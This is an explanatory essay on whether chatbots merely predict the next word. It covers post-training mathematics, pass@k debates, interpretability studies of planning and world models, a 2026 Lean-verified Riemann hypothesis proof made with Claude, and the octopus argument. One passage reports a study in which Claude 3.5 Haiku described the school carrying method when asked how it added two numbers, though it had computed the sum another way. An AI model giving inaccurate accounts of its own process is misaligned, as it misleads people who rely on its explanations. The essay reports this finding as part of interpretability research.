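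On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers combined the results of several attempts, well above the average human competitor. This training included no worked solutions to imitate, yet the model's reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. The reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, performance fell slightly.

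DeepSeek used a more mixed process to train the finished chatbot, DeepSeek-R1. It started with text prediction on thousands of example conversations, then used reinforcement learning, then more text prediction, and finally another round of reinforcement learning that included rewards for helpfulness and safety. So post-training can alternate between text prediction and reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning and next-word training are also mathematically closer than they look. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that if every sampled answer were correct and carried the same weight, the update in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would be the same as an imitation update. In general, it works like imitation of the model's own answers, with positive weights for right answers and negative weights for wrong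 ones. This gives the next-word explanation some support. But reinforcement learning uses text the model has just written, and pretraining never pushes a model away from a document because the document is wrong.

### What the score does to the probabilities

The usual objective in RLHF balances the reward against the distance from the starting model:

maximise: average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

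The divergence is the average, over answers that the new model writes, of log(new probability ÷ old probability). It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how much a given departure from the starting model costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

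Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. The wrong answer earns a reward of 0 and the right one earns 1, and β is 0.5. The wrong answer keeps its weight of 0.7, because exp(0) is 1. The right answer's weight becomes 0.3 × exp(1/0.5), or about 2.22. Dividing both weights by their total of 2.92 gives probabilities of about 0.24 for the wrong answer and 0.76 for the right one.

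The penalty explains why the right answer doesn't go all the way to 1. Leaving the model unchanged gives an objective of 0.30. Moving all the probability to the right answer gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 0.40. The mix of 0.24 and 0.76 gives 0.54, which is the maximum. A smaller β makes the penalty weaker:

| β | Probability of the wrong answer | Probability of the right answer |
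|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

DeepSeek set β to 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the model from which it measured divergence, so the penalty did little to hold the trained model near its starting point. Korbak and colleagues explain that without a penalty, the best solution is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Researchers have seen models move in this direction, producing less fluent and more repetitive text.

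Post-training changes what the probabilities mean. Before it, 0.7 could be an accurate estimate of how often text with this opening continues with the wrong answer. Afterward, 0.24 is the model's tendency to give that answer. It isn't a better estimate of that frequency, because the text in the world hasn't changed. The 0.76 isn't necessarily a good measure of confidence, because post-training can make a model's probabilities a worse guide to whether it is right.

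Korbak and colleagues would partly disagree with this reading. They treat the starting model as a set of prior beliefs and the reward as evidence that updates them, and they doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for this kind of training. On their account, the model remains a probability distribution over text rather than a system for picking the best action. But the updated distribution gives more weight to text that scores well on a measure developers choose, whether or not anyone has written such text.

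### The case that pretraining supplied the abilities

One could accept all of this and still argue that the next-word explanation leaves out little of importance. The formula above only multiplies old probabilities, so reinforcement learning might only select among answers that a text predictor could already produce.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. Each model got many tries at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any try succeeded. A model that succeeds on a single try with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of succeeding at least once in k tries. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of tries matters.

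| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success per try on problem A | 10% | 60% |
| Success per try on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with one try | 6% | 30% |
| Average score with 256 tries | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries.

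Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much harder because an answer has to pass a set of tests. The base model also gave high probabilities to solutions the trained model wrote, though this check used only two problems.

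Other experiments support the idea of selection. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right after reinforcement learning, but that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) changed how software drew answers from a base model without changing the model's parameters. The software repeatedly redrew parts of an answer, favouring versions to which the model assigned higher probability. This nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kind of task used in that training, and sometimes beat it on other tasks.

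The same seems to be true of facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models recalled more correct answers to general knowledge questions after reinforcement learning, but the gap narrowed as the number of tries approached 256. The training had mostly made existing knowledge easier to reach. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside models and found that the training changed the final output probabilities, not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. (An internal representation is information carried by the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.)

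Yue and colleagues found one method, distillation, that extended what a model could solve. It trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, and the resulting model did better than its base model however many tries each was given. Distillation teaches the model to imitate those solutions through next-token prediction, so in these experiments next-token prediction added abilities that reinforcement learning did not.

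This is good evidence about where abilities come from, but solving a problem at least once in 256 tries is a generous definition of ability. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is little use to a person who can't tell which answer is correct. For that person, a rise in the first-try success rate from 15.6% to 77.9% is a real change in what the chatbot can do.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities

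Some of the disagreement is about the measure. Training runs often use eight tries per problem. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a problem solved in even one of those eight tries is almost certain to be solved at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise the 256-try score, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers the score on other problems. In their experiment, extending training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised the one-try score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-try score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

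The average score can therefore fall even as a model gains new abilities. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed all 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems that the model had not yet solved in its eight tries, the 256-try score rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is strong evidence against treating the base model as a fixed upper limit, although raising the overall score required changing the standard method.

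The clearest case of a new ability comes from artificial puzzles. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They created new puzzles and a new programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters and some prior post-training solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 tries.

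Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, until the model occasionally found a full solution. After that, they rewarded only complete success. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. In other tests, it also handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills, but it usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

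Sampling explains both the failure and the success. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so the formula doesn't strictly rule any answer out. But training can only reward answers the model writes. If the right answer turns up once in 100,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including it.

Longer training may also help. Yao and colleagues argue that a model first concentrates on solutions it already finds often, which narrows its range. Once those are close to their maximum probability, a rare but better solution can start to become more likely, so training that stops early would show only the narrowing. The starting point matters too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model and raised both its one-try and 32-try scores on school mathematics.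 When the model was first trained by imitation, reinforcement learning only made it more consistent.

Yue and colleagues suggested that tasks with many steps of interaction might give different results from single answers. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by training a model to search for information. Some questions needed two searches in a row, such as one for a film's director and another for the director's nationality. With 64 tries per question, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77, and a model trained by imitation on the same problems solved 73.

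The gain over the starting model, five questions gained and one lost, is too small to settle much. The contrast with imitation is more convincing, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation didn't, and the reverse was true of only one. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search system, which scored higher with two attempts after training than its starting model did with 16. But in Yue and colleagues' work, many of the starting models needed far more than 16 attempts to overtake their trained versions.

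In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. If a model can already produce full solutions, reinforcement learning makes it produce them more often. If it has the separate skills but can't combine them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, as long as the model sometimes succeeds by chance or gets help from examples. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every separate skill still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. Adding a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills fixed this.

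*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the limits depend on the starting model, the task and the length of training. That is more plausible than the unqualified claim in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that "RL sharpens. It does not expand", which rests on a test of 30 problems. Many experiments on both sides used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about the largest chatbots. They do show that reinforcement learning works mostly with abilities the model gained in earlier training, and that it can sometimes build new ones from them.

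### Two meanings of "predict"

People who agree completely about what a chatbot can do could still disagree about whether it "predicts" words. In machine learning, people often call any model output a prediction. In that sense, a network that gives a probability for every possible next token is predicting the next token, however developers trained it.

Others think a model is predicting the next token only if there is an actual next token for it to get right. Pretraining text provides one, but reinforcement learning doesn't. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) therefore argues that after reinforcement learning "there's no meaningful sense" in which the model is trying to predict a specific token. Dalvi compares a chatbot to a chess program, which gives each possible next move a probability and uses those probabilities to choose moves that lead to wins.

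Pretraining makes a model's probabilities forecasts of the next word, and reinforcement learning moves them towards being tendencies in the model's own behaviour. For example, if a footballer takes 80% of penalties to the left, a goalkeeper who has studied the player might also arrive at 80%. That forecast would be wrong if the player changed habits, whereas the player's own tendency can be a good or bad strategy but not an inaccurate one.

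Post-training doesn't fully free the model from existing text, because imitation, the penalty for diverging from an earlier version of the model, and any pretraining text used in post-training all keep it tied to that text. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes readers who make a stronger objection, that post-training only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. It replies that these readers confuse different levels of description, and that people are also predictors at some levels and not at others.

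A reader commenting on Boris the Brave's post makes a better case for keeping the phrase. The reader suggests that people who call chatbots next-token predictors mean, without denying that reinforcement learning exists, that many of a chatbot's weaknesses still come from how much of its development was text prediction. One such weakness is uneven skill that depends on what the training data covered. This argument supports using the phrase to describe a chatbot's history and explain some of its faults, but it doesn't support the conclusion many learners draw, that a chatbot trained to predict text is only guessing what comes next in a text.

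## Does predicting one word at a time rule out planning, reasoning or understanding?

Even a chatbot that did nothing except predict text might still plan, reason or understand. Several AI literacy courses assume that it couldn't. Bergstrom and West state their method openly: "By thinking about what LLMs do, we can better understand what they don't do." Spelled out, the inference has three steps:

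1. A chatbot only outputs likely next words.
2. So it only keeps track of which words go together.
3. So it cannot plan, reason or understand.

It is fair to say that most chatbots write one token at a time, but it doesn't follow that they can't plan, reason or understand. Writing this way limits the form of the output but not the computation behind each token. A novelist typing also produces one character at a time, as did the person guessing letters in Shannon's guessing game.

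A more careful inference is that shallow word-tracking is likely but not certain, because training pushes a model towards whatever lowers its loss, and simple word patterns may be the easiest way to do that. This is a reasonable guess, and researchers can test it by looking at what models compute.

### Why training rewards preparation

Training a model to predict the next token can also produce calculations that help with later ones. At every token, the model computes long lists of numbers, and it can use many of them, as well as the text itself, when predicting later tokens. The training algorithm adds up the losses at all positions in a passage and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. A calculation at token 5 that doesn't help predict token 6 can therefore still lower the total loss if it helps predict token 12.

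In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested whether models prepare in this way. A model might compute something that doesn't help with the current token because it will help with later ones, which they call pre-caching. Or the numbers it computes for the current token might also happen to help with later ones. To distinguish these possibilities, they compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which the algorithm ignores how a calculation affects the loss on later tokens.

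The first experiment used an artificial task. A small network read a stream of random numbers and usually only had to repeat the current one, but at some steps it had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. The network had only two layers, too few to compute all ten sines accurately when the sum was due, so it could do well only by computing each sine when the number arrived and storing it.

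| How often the network needed the sum | Error after ordinary training | Error after myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% of steps | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% of steps | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| Every step | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A network that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26, so the network learned almost nothing about the sums from myopic training. With ordinary training, it learned to prepare even when it needed the sum at only 1% of steps. At that rate, it has a 90% chance (0.99 to the power of 10) of never using a given stored sine.

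The results for real language were weaker. Myopic training did little harm to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which suggests that the numbers useful for predicting the next token were mostly the ones useful later. Pre-caching mattered more in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Next-token training can therefore lead a model to prepare for later tokens, but how much it does so depends on the task and the model's size.

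### Changing the planned word

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for planning, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and make sense. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" early and written towards it.

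The Anthropic researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

The researchers then altered these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They could also make the line end in "green", a word from a different poem, by making a change at the line break, but the same change at other tokens had no effect on the final word.

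The middle of the line changed as well. The "rabbit" features had made the word "like" more probable, since a comparison is a natural way to mention a rabbit in a sentence about hunger. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the researchers' inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which loses the rhyme but introduces a meadow that "green" can describe. Other lines used the inserted word less naturally, such as one about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green".

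This is strong evidence that a next-token model can plan a few words ahead, because changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it. It doesn't show that models always plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model hadn't planned or because their method missed the plan. They also say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

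### How far ahead do other models plan?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. It isn't enough that a researcher can read the later word from the model's internal numbers, since a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output without planning.

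They tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the features for the planned word made models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features in models that had failed made them much better at it.

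Couplets were harder for the models. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and altering its rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end in the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. The models mostly wrote the second line with little planning, then used the sound of the first line near the end. This is much closer to improvisation than what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

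Two other groups tried simpler methods on more models. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models by adjusting their internal numbers. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and it was clearer in larger ones. But replacing the numbers there with those from a poem with a different rhyme affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

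The two results may be compatible. Artificially pushing a model toward a plan shows that it can respond to one, while swapping in numbers from another poem tests whether it normally relies on a plan at that point. Rhyme may also be a fairly easy test. *What's the Plan?* points out that earlier programs wrote passable verse with simple tools, so a model can rhyme without much planning.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is limited in these models because the next token during pretraining always comes from the real text. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning. These experiments didn't test that explanation directly.

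All of this concerns planning that a model does without writing it down. Many chatbots also write out reasoning before they answer, which can include a plan, a check of that plan and a new plan. Even a model that does no unwritten planning could therefore plan in writing, as a person does with pen and paper.

### A board that nobody showed the model

Bergstrom and West also tell learners that language models have no underlying model of the world. The best-known test of this uses Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a player has to know the colour of discs all over the board to tell which moves are legal.

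Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Each game was only a list of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", with one token for each square. The training data didn't include the board or the rules. The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another model only on games that began with three of them. When they tested it on games that began with the fourth, its error rate was still only about 0.02%, so it hadn't simply memorised whole games.

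They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal numbers. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of about 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. To check whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the numbers so that they represented a disc of the opposite colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that board.

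The probes that worked were small neural networks, so they might have computed part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that much simpler probes succeed if they are trained to distinguish "my disc" from "your disc" instead of black from white. The model had represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

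This shows that a model that only predicts the next token can do more than track which tokens go together. Legal moves depend on the board, so representing the board was a good way to predict them. Critics replied that a model might have many facts about a board without having a coherent picture of it. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argued that the network works out the board from many narrow rules, each covering a few squares in particular circumstances, rather than from the general rule that a person learns.

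In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised two tests of coherence. A coherent model should allow the same continuations after different lists of moves that lead to the same position, and it should be able to tell apart lists that lead to different positions. An Othello model trained on random games did well on these tests, but one trained on games between expert players did badly.

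The same researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' answers implied, it included streets that could not exist. Some models also handled detours poorly. When the researchers forced a wrong turn about 1% of the time, those models' share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to roughly two-thirds.

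A model can have an internal picture of its subject that is good enough for ordinary cases but wrong in unusual ones. Games and street grids are also much simpler than the world people write about, so success with Othello doesn't show that a chatbot has a sound model of physics. But a model with a faulty picture can still handle many new cases, just as a driver with a faulty map can find many new routes that someone who had only memorised old directions couldn't.

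### Logical reasoning and the Riemann hypothesis

Researchers can also test Bergstrom and West's warning against crediting language models with logical reasoning. In one very small example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed the sentence with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

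The researchers found that the model had both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and features for Texas that linked the two facts. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised phrase about Dallas can't explain that answer, because Dallas was still in the prompt.

Mathematics is a much harder test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it as the claim that the number of primes up to n differs by at most roughly the square root of n from the number expected if each whole number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime. Up to one million, the expected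 number is about 78,600 and the actual number is 78,498.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already checked that the statement in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, is the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that are mathematically guaranteed not to accept a false one.

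Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the main theorems depend. An invalid step in any of them would have made the check fail, so text that merely sounds logical would not have passed.

### What the human contributed

Claude had help from Levent Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he describes combining two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions in the argument, a choice he expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI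 announced a related technique, to 16 November.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) gives the human more weight in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He argues that current AI could not have found the proof without a brilliant mathematician to steer it, and that the work also relied on Lean and on more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Mathlib. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) is less sure how to divide the credit, and suspects in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge's skill with AI and his access to better models and more computing power both played a part.

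Human guidance is a good reason not to say that Claude proved the hypothesis by itself, but a much weaker reason to say that it didn't reason, because by Alpöge's account much of the argument was beyond his own expertise. Other results in 2026 needed less human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report contrasting Alpöge's long collaboration with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), it put its results fully into Lean.

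Claude and Alpöge, rather than Lean, picked out the promising lines of argument. Lean can fill in some routine steps and report when a step fails, so the finished proof doesn't show how many attempts went wrong. But Lean needs a proposed argument to check, and there are far too many possibilities to try them all. If there were ten plausible moves at each of 100 points in an argument, there would be 10^100 possible routes.

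Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. He cites its length of 250,000 pages as a sign of inelegance, but Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines of Lean, posted five days after the original. Marcus makes a stronger point when he says that success in mathematics may not carry over to areas such as business or biology, where no program can check each step.

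Bergstrom and West published their course in 2025, when few people expected anything like this. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters were still predicting a date of about 2035 just before the announcement. The models of 2025 also gave teachers more reason for doubt. But the course bases its warning partly on the fact that those models generate text by prediction, and Claude still writes one token at a time. If writing this way ruled out logical reasoning, it would have ruled out this proof too.

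### The octopus argument

A valid proof doesn't show whether the model understands it. At the end of November, no person understood the whole argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The most influential argument that language models can't understand comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) It appeared a year before the stochastic parrots paper, and its premises are as follows:

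- Form is the visible or audible part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the link between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
- To understand an expression is to work out that intention from the form.
- A language model trained only on text has access only to form.
- Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn how it links to things outside language.

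If all four are true, a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it reads.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that person's place.

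The octopus gets through small talk easily. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with praise, as it has seen people do. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out useful advice.

Bender and Koller tried a similar question on GPT-2, which gave useless answers. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but this doesn't refute the argument, because Bender and Koller could reply that the training text contains plenty about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. With that reply, however, the usefulness of a chatbot's answers is no longer evidence either way about whether it understands. The argument is now about what the word "meaning" should cover, and it can't be used to predict which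 tasks a chatbot will fail.

Critics have replied most directly to the premise that form isn't enough. People write about the world, so text contains traces of how the world is arranged. The Othello model received only form, a list of tokens, and still recovered the arrangement of the board. A defender of the octopus argument can answer that the model's numbers match the structure of a board but aren't about actual discs, since the same numbers might describe another system with that structure.

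In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a language model's words might refer to things through the people whose text it learned from, much as our word "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle. Most people who talk about him have never met him, but they belong to a chain of speakers that goes back to people who did. It is still open to dispute whether a model can belong to such a chain without intending to use words as other speakers do.

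Other critics reject the definition of meaning. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Knowing what "aunt" means, for example, is largely knowing how it relates to "sister", "parent" and "child". On this view, a system can learn a lot of meaning from text, and a direct link to objects adds meaning but isn't necessary for it.

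The premise that models learn only from form has become less accurate since 2020. Many chatbots also learn from images, and post-training gives them feedback from human judgements and from whether programs pass tests. Bender and Koller wrote that meaning might be learnable if the training data included more than form, and they discussed computer code with tests as a possible case. A defender of the premise can still argue that pictures and test results give a model much less contact with the world than a child has, but that argument concerns how much a chatbot understands and doesn't prove that it understands nothing.

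### Understanding differently and not understanding at all

Experiments give some support to the claim that chatbots don't understand as people do, but count against the stronger claim that chatbots don't process meaning at all.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation was the same in all three languages. Of the 27 features they examined in the shared parts, 20 were active for every version of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", it gave a synonym instead.

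The English, French and Chinese words share a meaning but look nothing alike and appear among different neighbouring words, so the model was using information about meaning in at least one ordinary sense. The experiment doesn't show that the model has intentions, or that its words refer to things. A person who thines that meaning requires these can accept every result and still say that the model doesn't understand, but should explain that this is a view about what understanding is, not a finding about how chatbots work.

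The same work also shows a model doing addition differently from people. To add 36 and 59, the model worked along two paths at once. One estimated that the answer was near 92, while the other calculated that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply instead described the method that schools teach, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had learned to add and to explain addition separately.

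## Do language models represent whether a statement is true?

Bergstrom and West's claim that language models have no fundamental sense of truth and falsehood is partly about what happens inside the network. If it is right, the numbers a model computes for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" shouldn't differ in any way that reflects which is true. Researchers have been testing this since at least 2022. They can use the internal numbers of many models to tell whether a simple factual statement is true, but the signal is less general than the early results suggested, and models that have it still write falsehoods.

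Information about whether a statement is true can help a model predict the text that follows. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of "The sun orbits the Earth". Text that begins this way is likely to go on to call the idea an old misconception, while text that begins "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. True statements also tend to appear near other true statements, as in an encyclopedia. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small network on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false, which improved its predictions of later tokens. Next-token training can therefore lead a model to represent whether a statement is true, though large models may come to do so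 in other ways.

### How a probe works

To look for such a signal, researchers collect statements and label each one true or false. They run each statement through the model and record the list of numbers, h, that one layer computes at the last token, because only the last token has information about the whole statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, h contains 4,096 numbers. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a value between 0 and 1:

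probability that the statement is true = σ(w·h + b)

In an invented example, h has three numbers, the weights w are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2, and b is −0.5. If a true statement has h = (2, −1, 0.5), the total is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.6, and σ gives 0.83. If a false statement has h = (−1, 1, 0.5), the total is −1.6, and σ gives 0.17. Training adjusts w and b until as many statements as possible fall on the correct side, and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving h along it changes the probe's classification from false to true.

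A probe with thousands of weights can easily pick up accidental features of its training statements, so it needs to be tested on a topic it wasn't trained on. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Their probes were small neural networks, slightly more complicated than the formula above. The best probes averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b, an early open model, and 83% on the newer LLaMA2-7b, compared with about 50% for guessing.

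When the researchers gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it whether each statement was true, it was right only about 54% of the time. Its internal numbers therefore held information that its answers didn't show. The probes were less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written. They reached at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers used some of those sentences to choose a better cut-off between true and false.

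### Changing the model's verdict

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) changed models' internal numbers to test whether the models use what a probe finds. They studied three sizes of LLaMA-2 and used only simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

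They then subtracted the average of h over false statements from its average over true ones, which gives another truth direction without any fitting. They gave the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one about a Spanish word. They added the direction to the model's numbers for the new statement if it was false and subtracted it if it was true.

Marks and Tegmark scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labelled true ones. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. A score of 0.85 would raise the difference for false statements from −0.8 to 0.56, so the model would favour TRUE. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for shifting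 false statements towards TRUE and 0.97 for shifting true statements towards FALSE. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.81 and 0.95.

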